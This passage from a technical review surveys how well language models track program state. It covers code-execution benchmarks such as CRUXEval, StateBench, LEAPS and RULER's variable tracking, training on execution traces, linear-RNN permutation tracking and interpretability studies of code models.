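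```
def f(nums):
    for i in range(1 - len(nums), 0):
        nums.append(nums[i])
    return nums
```

Negative indices count from the end, so `nums[-4]` is the fourth item from the end. For the input `[2, 6, 1, 3, 1]`, the loop first appends 6. This lengthens the list, so the third item from the end changes from 1 to 3. The four rounds append 6, 3, 6 and 6. GPT-4 answered 6, 1, 3 and 1, which would be correct if the list did not change during the loop.

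Another function reverses a list, then reverses everything between the two ends, and continues inward. Even when it wrote out its reasoning, GPT-4 gave the list as it stands after the first reversal. Perhaps it matched the code to a familiar way of reversing a list and did not account for the outer loop. Other errors did not involve tracking, such as when GPT-4 answered as if 6,173 lay between 0 and 1,000. A CRUXEval score therefore reflects knowledge of Python and simple reasoning about values as well as state tracking.

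### More instructions and longer runs

CRUXEval's functions are too short to show how accuracy changes with length. In *Code Simulation Challenges for Large Language Models*, La Malfa, Weinhuber and colleagues (2024) varied the number of instructions in programs without loops or branches. Llama 2 70B and two other models became much less accurate with only 10 instructions of a single type, such as additions and subtractions. GPT-4 did better, but its accuracy also fell, for example at 30 instructions.

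A follow-up, *Code Simulation as a Proxy for High-order Tasks in Large Language Models* (2025), varied the *critical path*, the part of a program that affects the variable in question. In programs of 20 or 30 lines, GPT-4 was more accurate overall than GPT-3.5, but its accuracy fell more steeply as the critical path approached the length of the whole program. Most errors occurred when a model gave the result without simulating the code. But the experiment didn't control when models skipped the simulation, so the programs they answered directly may have differed from the rest.

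Chen and colleagues tested newer models on 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs, most of them from programming contests. Each case has a shorter and a longer run of the same program. The model has to predict the final output of both runs and the values of selected variables at two points in the longer run, one during a loop and one just after it. The models had no tools. The table gives the percentage of completed responses that were correct.

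| Model and setting | Short run, output | Long run, output | Variables during loop | Variables after loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal reasoning | 46.2 | 32.9 | 7.8 | 12.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high reasoning | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, no reasoning | 19.2 | 14.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| GLM-5.3, high reasoning | 87.2 | 64.5 | 36.2 | 33.2 |
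| Qwen3.8 27B, high reasoning | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, no reasoning | 12.2 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Reasoning before the answer makes a larger difference than the choice of model. Without it, DeepSeek and Qwen could almost never give the variables' values correctly, though they sometimes got the final output right. Giving the values is harder partly because every one has to be correct and in a fixed format. In the contest loop, the question about the state after the loop requires `cnt1` and `dp1` as well as `ans`, the final output, so a model that found a formula for `ans` would still have to work out the other two.

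For Python programs, switching to the longer run turned 528 correct answers wrong and 147 wrong answers correct. With high reasoning, the numbers were 339 and 26. The changes were much more balanced when models answered with little or no reasoning, and some of those direct answers may have been lucky guesses.

A new input that makes a program run longer can also change the branches, the size of the numbers and the length of the answer, so the longer runs do not isolate the effect of length. After Chen and colleagues controlled for the task, the model and the source of the program, doubling the number of executed steps raised the odds of an error by only about 5 percent, and the uncertainty range included zero. Shortcuts could explain this small effect, since a regular loop of 1,000 rounds may be easier to predict than an irregular one of 50. The hardest program was a library routine for an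 optimization problem on networks. The best model answered 6 of 120 questions about it correctly, and the others answered none correctly.

*How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) counts the decisions, such as `if` conditions, that a program makes as it runs. Accuracy fell significantly as the count rose to three but partly recovered in programs with 6 to 15 decisions, and the overall relationship was weak. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy did not fall as the count rose.

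In a related task, a model predicts the correct result for a programming problem from the problem's description. *DuET* (2026) tests GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2024, and compares running code that the model wrote with having the model work through its own pseudocode. Working through pseudocode was often more accurate for runs of up to about 100 steps. Generated code can contain bugs, which an interpreter executes as written, while a model can still reach the correct answer. The result therefore doesn't show that GPT-4 Turbo executes programs better than a computer does.

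### Training on execution traces

Ordinary code rarely states what its variables contain while it runs. To supply this information, *CWM* (2025) recorded Python programs during execution and trained Meta's 32-billion-parameter Code World Model to continue the recordings. Each recording alternates between a line of code and the local variables at that point. Each function call has its own set of variables, which makes the scope explicit.

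*Debugging code world models* explains that the format saves space by writing two dots for any variable that has not changed. In the fourth round of the contest loop, for example, the state after `ans += dp1` would give `ans` as 5 and dots for everything else. So even with a complete trace, the model has to recall earlier values. To use `cnt0` in a later round, it has to find the last place where the trace gives that variable's value.

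Chen and colleagues cite a test of this training on a version with 8 billion parameters. Adding Python traces raised its score on CRUXEval's output task, which tests whether a model can predict what code returns, from 44.6 to 73.9 percent. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix problems in real software, barely changed, going from 18.6 to 18.4 percent after further training.

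*Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) trains CWM and a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, to solve contest problems and predict programs' outputs. The combined training makes them worse at predicting outputs than training on that task alone. They can still reliably predict what their own programs will do, which was difficult for earlier models.

*Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026) describes models that respond to debugger commands, such as a jump to a chosen line. Even with trace training, the models predicted the result of a jump less accurately the more states it skipped. The decline was steeper for a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained from scratch than for a version of the 32-billion-parameter CWM.

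### Permutations as interpreter sessions

CWM's traces give the state after every line. A log or an interactive session shows only what someone chose to print, so a model has to track the rest itself. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems and colleagues turned permutation problems into sessions of this kind. A short one might look like this:

```
>>> a, b, c = 1, 2, 3
>>> a, b = b, a
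>>> b, c = c, b
>>> print(b)
3
```

The network needs the state only to predict the printed value. Each print reveals only part of the state, because if it revealed every variable, the network would not need any information from before that print.

The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a small pretrained transformer, on sessions with 64 commands and five variables. When each command swapped two variables, the model could learn the task from frequent prints, but its accuracy dropped quickly as the gap between prints grew from one command to four. When each command rearranged all five variables, the model did not learn the task even with a print after every command.

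They then trained three networks of similar size from scratch: a transformer and two versions of DeltaNet, one of which allowed negative eigenvalues. Training progressed from 8 commands with a print after each one to 64 commands with a print after every eighth. The test used 128 commands with a print after every sixteenth. Only the DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues tracked the variables reliably, and it did so in all five training runs.

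A lack of depth is unlikely to explain the transformer's failure. It had 18 layers, and the 12-layer transformers of Li, Guo and Andreas learned to compose 100 permutations. But those transformers trained on far more sequences, with the complete state as a label after every update. Siems and colleagues used 15,000 sessions in each of four stages, with only part of the state printed. DeltaNet learned to track state from this much more limited data, but the result leaves open whether a transformer would succeed with more data.

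#### A single tracking head

In the trained DeltaNet, only head 3 in layer 12 consistently set its write strength $\beta$ to 2, the value needed for a swap. Its keys also varied in fewer directions than those of any other head. This is expected of a head that performs swaps, because the keys for the ten possible swaps of five objects lie in a four-dimensional space.

To test whether the network used this head, the researchers gradually reduced the range of $\beta$ in each head of layer 12 until negative eigenvalues were impossible. Accuracy fell only when they restricted head 3. This result supports the claim that no other head in that layer needs negative eigenvalues, which is narrower than their conclusion that head 3 alone enables the tracking. Head 3 may still depend on other layers to turn the text of a command into a series of swaps.

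#### Updates the model cannot see

In these sessions, the network's input includes every update. Siems and colleagues argue that with real code, a model often can't be certain what happened. A branch may depend on a random number or on a reply from another computer. The model may also skip a loop that takes a lot of computation and only estimate its result, or have to infer an input from an output, as in CRUXEval's second task. In such cases, it needs a probability for each possible state.

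A print rules out some states, and the probabilities of the others must be rescaled so that they add up to 1. If $b(q)$ is the probability of state $q$ before the print, and $R$ is the set of states that fit what it shows, the new probability of each state in $R$ is

$$b'(q) = \frac{b(q)}{\sum_{k \in R} b(k)} .$$

The division is not linear, so a linear RNN cannot do it inside its recurrence. In the paper's example, a program is in state 2 or 3 with equal probability. A random update moves it to state 1 half the time, and then a print shows that it is not in state 1. The table gives the values for states 1, 2 and 3 as the update and print happen twice.

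| | Linear state | Correct probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 |
| Random update | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 |
| Print | 0, 1/4, 1/4 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 |
| Random update | 1/4, 1/8, 1/8 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 |
| Print | 0, 1/8, 1/8 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 |

A later, nonlinear part of the network can rescale the values when it reads them, but only while they are large enough to store. The smallest positive number in the standard 16-bit format is $2^{-24}$, so after 24 cycles the values would round to zero. A format with a wider range only postpones this.

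For permutations, a network can instead store the probability that each position holds each object. When a print shows an object's position, the network can set that probability to 1. This works if the prints regularly cover all the objects. But if a program keeps randomly swapping objects 2 and 3, and each print shows only that object 2 is in position 2, the stored value for object 3 halves every time. Object 3 must be in position 3, but nothing restores its value.

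Siems and colleagues consider these examples strong evidence of a general difficulty for linear RNNs, but they analyse only two ways of storing the probabilities and do not test trained networks on uncertain updates. Hidden updates can't explain the wrong outputs on CRUXEval or in the tests of Chen and colleagues, because those programs are deterministic and the model sees both the code and the input.

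### Inside code models

Almost nothing is known about how a large language model executes a whole program internally. Researchers have identified components that link a name to a value, but they have not shown how a single model chooses branches, counts loop iterations and keeps different functions' variables separate. The clearest circuits have been found in small networks designed to be easy to analyse.

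#### The type of a variable

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest networks, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each unit had few connections to trace. For a given task, they then removed as many units as possible while keeping the error low, replacing each one's activity with its average.

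One task is to track whether a variable named `current` contains a set or a string. The program begins with either `current = set()` or `current = ""`. Later, the network has to continue the name `current` with `.add` for a set or `+=` for a string. Gao and colleagues believe that it uses two attention heads:

1. A head in layer 4 copies the name `current` to the token `set()` or `""`.
2. A head in layer 6 uses the later `current` to find that token by its name, and copies the type to the end of the text.

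Wu, Geiger and Millière's network used the same arrangement, storing a variable's name beside its number. In this task the variable always has the same name and never changes type, so the circuit shows how a network retrieves a type but not how it would replace one.

Another circuit from the same study tracks a quantity that does change, the depth of nested lists. One attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text, and a second tests whether the average is high enough to call for two closing brackets. The researchers used this explanation to predict mistakes. An unmatched bracket in a comment made the network close a simple list twice, and a very long nested list diluted the average enough that the network closed it only once. Dilution also caused errors in ordinary transformers of similar ability, which suggests that they track depth just as crudely.

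The method will not scale easily to large models. Sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary networks of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues say stronger models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

#### The role of a variable

In *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026) looked for more abstract information in five ordinary models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. They used a list of eleven *variable roles* from research on how people understand programs. For example, a *stepper* goes through a predictable series of values, a *gatherer* accumulates contributions, and a *most-wanted holder* keeps the best value so far. In the contest loop, `ans` is a gatherer.

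The researchers automatically labelled variables by role in 126,926 source files and trained linear probes to recognize each role. The probes averaged 0.90 on a measure where uninformative scores get 0.50. Replacing the variables' names with neutral ones made little difference. The probes worked much better at the end of a statement than at the variable's name, which is plausible because the expression that determines the new value often comes after the name.

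Edits that removed a variable's role were a harder test. The probes scored the original higher than the edited version in 81 to 88 percent of pairs, compared with 75 percent for a classifier that used only the code's text. But at thresholds chosen beforehand, the probes still assigned the old role to 68 to 71 percent of the edited variables. They had evidently learned more about the kind of code in which a role occurs than about the behaviour that defines it.

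Vasson and colleagues also tried to change the roles in programs that three of the models wrote, using individual features found by *sparse autoencoders*, networks that break a model's internal vectors down into a small number of active components. In the largest model, removing a feature made the associated role disappear in 131 of 187 cases, but only 15 of the resulting programs passed their tests. Across all three models, programs that changed roles and passed their tests were not clearly more common with these features than with random directions.

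A role is a fixed description of how a program uses a variable, so a model could represent `ans` as a gatherer throughout the loop without representing that it holds 5 after the fourth character.

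## Behavioural tests: how long a chain models can follow

Researchers can measure how long a chain a model can follow by lengthening a problem until the model answers wrongly. The length depends heavily on the kind of update. The strongest current models can find the latest value of a variable in a long text, but in texts of the same length they lose track of variables that swap values.

### One sequence at four levels

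Easy and hard problems usually differ in many ways at once. StateBench, the benchmark in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, avoids much of this by deriving all four levels of difficulty from the same source sequence. The source belongs to the general level. It gives every variable a starting value, then mixes swaps with up to 64 overwrites by constants. Each swap takes three assignments because it goes through a temporary variable. The other versions keep the assignments in the same places but change what they assign. In this short example, the starting values are `a = 8`, `b = 11` and `t = 20`, and sums are modulo 100:

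| Step | General | Soluble | Aperiodic | r-trivial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `t = a` | `t = t + 88` | `t = 8` | `t = 20` |
| 2 | `a = b` | `a = a + 3` | `a = 11` | `a = 8` |
| 3 | `b = t` | `b = b + 97` | `b = 8` | `b = 11` |
| 4 | `a = 38` | `a = 38` | `a = 38` | `a = 8` |
| Final `a`, `b`, `t` | 38, 8, 8 | 38, 8, 8 | 38, 8, 8 | 8, 11, 20 |

In the r-trivial version, each assignment repeats the variable's starting value, so its value never changes. The other three versions pass through the same states, so if a model does well on one and badly on another, the kind of update must be the cause.

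The problems have 2 to 16 variables and 8 to 64,000 assignments, with a median of 49 assignments. Each comes with five possible final states, so random guessing is right 20 percent of the time. The six formats are integer code, spreadsheet cells, people in rooms, magic numbers in an essay, painted cubes and status lights. For instance, the assignment `a = c` becomes "Paint cube 1 the same color as cube 3" in the cube format and "Alice moves to Carol's current location" in the room format.

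### Small networks trained on the task

The researchers trained networks with 275 million parameters from scratch on sequences of up to 256 assignments and tested them on sequences of up to 64,000. They compared transformers with and without position codes, GDN with its write strength $\beta$ capped at 1 or at 2, and hybrids that combine GDN with attention.

Transformers with and without position codes both learned the write-once and overwrite problems at the training lengths. Without position codes, accuracy began to fall as soon as sequences had more than 256 assignments, but with them it held until about ten times that length. The transformers also failed to generalize on the soluble problems and did not fully learn the general problems even at the training lengths.

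GDN solved the three lower levels perfectly, including on sequences far longer than those in training. At the general level, both versions did well on sequences of the training lengths. The version with $\beta$ capped at 1 got worse as soon as sequences exceeded those lengths, while the version with $\beta$ up to 2 held up to about ten times the training length. The hybrids performed much like their GDN layers would alone.

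This ranking of the architectures largely agrees with the theory, but the theory does not predict how long a chain each one can follow. Even where weights exist that would work for chains of any length, training produced weights that worked only up to a certain length.

Rounding could explain why GDN with $\beta$ capped at 1 solved the soluble problems, but the design of those problems may also allow a shortcut. Each increment turns one value already in play into another, so the increments are not random. In the example, only 8 and 11 differ by 3, so after `a = a + 3` the value of `a` must be 11. A network could therefore work out a variable's value from its latest increment and the constants in the text, without adding up the earlier increments. The shortcut becomes less reliable with many values in play, since several pairs may differ by the same amount, and random increments would remove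 it.

### Sensitivity and error

Two general problems of the same length can differ in how many of their assignments affect the final state. If constants overwrite all the variables near the end, a model can ignore the earlier assignments. At the median sensitivity of 0.75, about 190 out of 256 assignments could change the final state. Even the networks that learned the general level at the training lengths made more errors on problems with higher sensitivity.

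This fits the theory that sensitive functions are hard to learn. However, a problem in which more assignments matter is also effectively longer, so the comparison does not show whether sensitivity or length causes the difficulty. Sorting the training sequences from low to high sensitivity made almost no difference, except for a slight gain at the training lengths for transformers with position codes.

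Many CRUXEval functions are as sensitive as the soluble and general problems, yet Meta's Code World Model predicts nearly all of CRUXEval's outputs correctly. High sensitivity evidently does not make a short run hard for a strong model. It matters more in long runs, where a model can safely ignore few of the steps.

### Pretrained models and the effect of format

Models that had learned only from general text and code did much worse than the small specialised models. These general models were Olmo 3 7B, its hybrid version and several smaller models trained on the same data. Most of their training texts had no more than 8,000 tokens, but a final phase used texts of up to 64,000. The reported scores are optimistic because each model's score comes from whichever of the six formats suited it best.

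All the models did well on write-once problems except a 275-million-parameter transformer, which fell to chance on texts longer than 8,000 tokens. On overwrite problems, the two 7-billion-parameter models reached only about 90 percent. Accuracy slipped within the first 8,000 tokens and dropped noticeably beyond them. On general problems, every model was at chance at every length.

Olmo Hybrid stays at chance even though its GDN layers allow $\beta$ up to 2. Its design cannot be the cause, because a hybrid of the same type with about one twenty-fifth as many parameters learned the general problems when trained on them. Training on trillions of tokens of ordinary text and code did not teach Olmo Hybrid to use its layers to solve these problems.

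The choice of format can hide or exaggerate such failures. The gap between the essay and spreadsheet formats was largest for small models, but the 7-billion-parameter models also handled longer texts in the essay format than in the spreadsheet format. The essay format comes from RULER, the long-text benchmark on which Olmo Hybrid did well. Similar sentences are common in tests of long-context models, so the models may have been trained on them. The essay also leaves room for fewer assignments in a text of a given length. Neither explanation has much to do with state tracking, so a score from a single format is hard to interpret.

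### Frontier models

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* also tested four commercial models: Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. These models had to write out the final state instead of choosing among five options. All four did well on write-once and overwrite problems, but they failed on soluble and general problems once the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. The paper describes this failure as chance accuracy in one place and near-zero performance in another. The two are nearly the same when a model has to write out the answer, because a guess rarely gets several variables right.

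The range is in tokens, so the number of updates it covers is an estimate. The longest general problem has 64,000 assignments and about 939,000 tokens, or about 15 tokens per assignment. At that rate, the models failed at roughly 700 to 4,400 assignments, or at most 230 to 1,500 swaps. A terser format would fit more assignments into the same number of tokens.

The appendices give no reasoning effort, output limit or tool access for these models, and the result means something different in each case:

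- If the models answered with little or no reasoning, the test measured what they can do in one or a few forward passes, where theory predicts difficulty.
- If they could reason up to a fixed limit, they may have run out of space. Writing five values after each swap takes perhaps 20 tokens, so 1,000 swaps need about 20,000.
- If they had unlimited space, small slips would be enough. A model that gets each swap right 99.5 percent of the time completes 1,000 of them without an error in less than 1 percent of runs.
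- If they could run code, the failure would be surprising, since a short program solves any of these problems.

The result is therefore good evidence that current models are unreliable on such problems in at least one ordinary setting, but it does not show how many swaps they could follow if they were allowed to write long enough responses.

#### Cups, coins and market orders

*LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) reports its settings: medium reasoning effort for the commercial models, about 16,000 extra tokens for reasoning, and an instruction not to rely on code. One of its tasks has 100 tables, each with five cups and three balls. The text lists random swaps, each between two cups at the same table, then asks about the balls on a single table. One related task involves piles of coins, and another involves buy and sell orders in a market.

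With inputs of 512,000 tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and three other commercial models often did no better on these tasks than a naive strategy, such as guessing the cups at random or assuming that the piles had not changed. The same models scored almost perfectly on recall tests.

A model could make the cup task much shorter by ignoring swaps that don't concern the table in question, since only about one in 100 does. If a swap takes 15 tokens, a text of 128,000 tokens contains about 8,500 swaps, about 85 of which matter. But many models went through all the operations one by one until they ran out of tokens. Yen and colleagues raised the reasoning budget of several open models from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens, which sometimes improved scores, but a further increase to 32,000 brought no clear gain. They suspect a fundamental limit in how models use their internal representations. A poor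 choice of method would also explain the plateau, because copying out 8,500 swaps takes well over 100,000 tokens.

Their coin task is independent evidence that the kind of update matters. In the standard version, 10 percent of the operations swap two piles and the rest add or remove a coin. Raising the share of swaps to 90 percent cut scores on shorter texts by as much as half. A model can count additions and removals in any order, but it cannot do that with swaps. At 128,000 tokens, scores on both versions were about the same, and below that of the naive strategy.

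Yen and colleagues also listed the market orders from last to first, which hardly changed the scores. They take this as a sign that models do not necessarily process updates in sequence. That would agree with what Tang and colleagues found for box stories, but a model that fails to track the market would also score about the same in either direction.

### RULER's variable tracking

RULER includes a widely used task called variable tracking. *ARM* (2026) gives an example with two chains of assignments hidden in irrelevant text. One chain sets `X1 = 12345`, then `X2 = X1` and `X3 = X2`, and the model has to find all variables with the value 12345. The prompt that *Learning how to Forget* (2026) reproduces includes the number of variables to find.

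No variable in this example changes value, so the task tests pointer following, not updating. *Predicting Future Utility* (2026) lists it under multi-hop tracing. Longer versions add irrelevant text, not more hops, so a good score at 128,000 tokens shows that a model can find a few links that are far apart, but not that it can follow a long chain.

Scores on this task vary widely. *Self-Pruned Key-Value Attention* (2026) reports perfect accuracy at 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026), Mistral-7B scores 88.8 percent at 32,000 tokens and Llama-3.1-8B scores 82.2 percent at 128,000. In *Accelerating Mixture of Block Attention via Dynamic Routing* (2026), the baseline scores of five models range from 55 to 98 percent at 64,000 tokens and from 28 to 93 percent at 128,000. Doubling the length lowered one of these models' scores by one point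 and another's by 27.

Methods that save computation by letting each token attend to only part of the text particularly impair variable tracking. In the same five models, one such method lowered the variable-tracking score by an average of 26 points at 64,000 tokens, which was more than half of the total loss across RULER's 13 tasks. The loss does not simply grow with length. At 128,000 tokens it averaged only 8 points, and one model improved. A likely reason for the impairment is that a chain breaks if the model misses any link, whereas ordinary retrieval often needs only one passage.

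Model size and depth matter too. The models in *FreeSolo* (2026), with 340 and 800 million parameters, score below 5 percent even at 2,000 tokens. *Accordion* (2026) describes a model that can run some of its layers repeatedly. At 32,000 tokens, more repetitions helped mainly with variable tracking and with finding one key among several similar ones. The gain on variable tracking fits the theory that following more hops requires more rounds of attention, though the key-finding task involves no chain.

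A very low score may have nothing to do with the length of the text. The model in *RidgeFill* (2026) scored perfectly on most retrieval tasks at 16,000 and 32,000 tokens but scored zero on variable tracking. The RULER benchmark normally supplies the beginning of the answer. Without that beginning, the model used up its 30 output tokens before it reached a value. *Virtual Head Attention* (2026) compares two attention designs that score 83 and 3 percent at 128,000 tokens. The weaker one already scored 3.2 percent at 32,000, so the extra text cannot explain its low score.

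### Stories and human readers

Much smaller models do well on short stories. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* tests models on stories in which a character tidies her room. In one, Anna puts a postcard into a box, notices a scarf in a basket, moves the scarf to a drawer, finds a watch there, and puts the watch into the box. The question is where one of the objects ends up. The stories have five levels of complexity, from one object in one place to four objects in four places.

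The researchers gave stories from the first four levels to 48 native English speakers, with up to 40 seconds to read each one and 15 seconds to answer. After the researchers excluded participants who scored below 50 percent, the remaining readers named the right place 75.3 percent of the time and chose correctly between two options 79.3 percent of the time. Accuracy in naming the place fell from 87 percent at the first level to 65 percent at the fourth. How recently the story had mentioned the object made no significant difference.

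The main measure for models compared the probabilities they gave to two continuations. For example, Dora later takes the photo out of the bag, where it is, or out of the drawer. Pythia's accuracy rose from 53.5 percent with 70 million parameters to 89.6 percent with 12 billion, and the versions with at least 410 million matched the human readers. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B were nearly perfect at all levels. Replacing the objects with invented words or with absurd choices, such as a volcano or silence, changed accuracy by no more than 3 points, so the models did not rely on knowing where keys and letters usually go.

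How models compare with people depends on the measure. When models had to name the place, an instruction-tuned OLMo 2 model with 13 billion parameters was right 65.6 percent of the time, less often than the human readers. The 32-billion-parameter version was right 93.5 percent of the time. These averages include the fifth level, which people did not attempt, but they show that the sub-billion figure applies to choosing between two continuations, not to answering a question.

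The human scores are also a low standard for comparison. At the first level, where the character puts one object in one place, readers got 13 percent of the answers wrong. These errors probably reflect haste or inattention, which would lower the scores on harder stories too.

The task itself, as well as the artificial wording, could make the earlier box tests harder. In those tests a model must list everything a box contains, while in the stories it only has to say where one named object is. An experiment that changed only the wording could show how much of the difference comes from natural language.

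#### Why both results can be true

In all the example stories in the paper, the last sentence that mentions the object also names its final place. Each story is therefore an overwrite problem in the hierarchy, with one or two writes. The frontier models that failed on swaps did well on overwrites in much longer texts, so the StateBench results would lead us to expect success on the stories.

A long series of swaps contains no such sentence, so the model may have to combine hundreds of swaps correctly. A story could require the same work if Anna repeatedly swapped the contents of the box and the basket without the text naming what she moved. Nearly perfect scores on the existing stories do not show whether a model could follow such a story.

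### Lengths at which models fail

The table collects the lengths from these experiments, including two tasks on which the models did not fail. The five rows for small networks are comparable because those networks had the same training data and test. The other rows can't be reliably ranked against each other because they differ in units, criteria and training. A limit in assignments measures the number of updates, while a limit in tokens also depends on wording and irrelevant text. The criteria for a limit range from the first drop in accuracy to a complete collapse, and some models trained on the task while others had never seen it.

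| Task | Model | Setting | Criterion | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StateBench, write once and overwrite | transformer without position codes, 275M | trained on up to 256 assignments | accuracy begins to fall | just over 256 assignments |
| StateBench, write once and overwrite | transformer with position codes, 275M | trained on up to 256 assignments | accuracy begins to fall | about 2,500 assignments |
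| StateBench, general | both transformers, 275M | trained on up to 256 assignments | not fully learned | within 256 assignments |
| StateBench, general | GDN, $\beta \le 1$, 275M | trained on up to 256 assignments | accuracy begins to fall | just over 256 assignments |
| StateBench, general | GDN, $\beta \le 2$, 275M | trained on up to 256 assignments | accuracy begins to fall | about 2,500 assignments |
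| StateBench, overwrite | Olmo 3 7B and Olmo Hybrid | no training on the task, best of six formats | noticeable drop | beyond 8,000 tokens |
| StateBench, general | Olmo 3 7B and Olmo Hybrid | no training on the task, best of six formats | chance (20%) | every length tested |
| StateBench, soluble and general | Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Luna | free answer; effort, output limit and tools not reported | chance or near zero | between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens |
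| Cups, coins and market orders | five commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Sol | medium effort, 16,000 extra tokens, no code | often no better than a naive strategy | 512,000 tokens |
| RULER variable tracking | Llama-3.1-8B | standard attention, few hops | 82% correct | no collapse at 128,000 tokens |
| Stories | Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B | one question about one object | nearly perfect | no failure with up to four objects |
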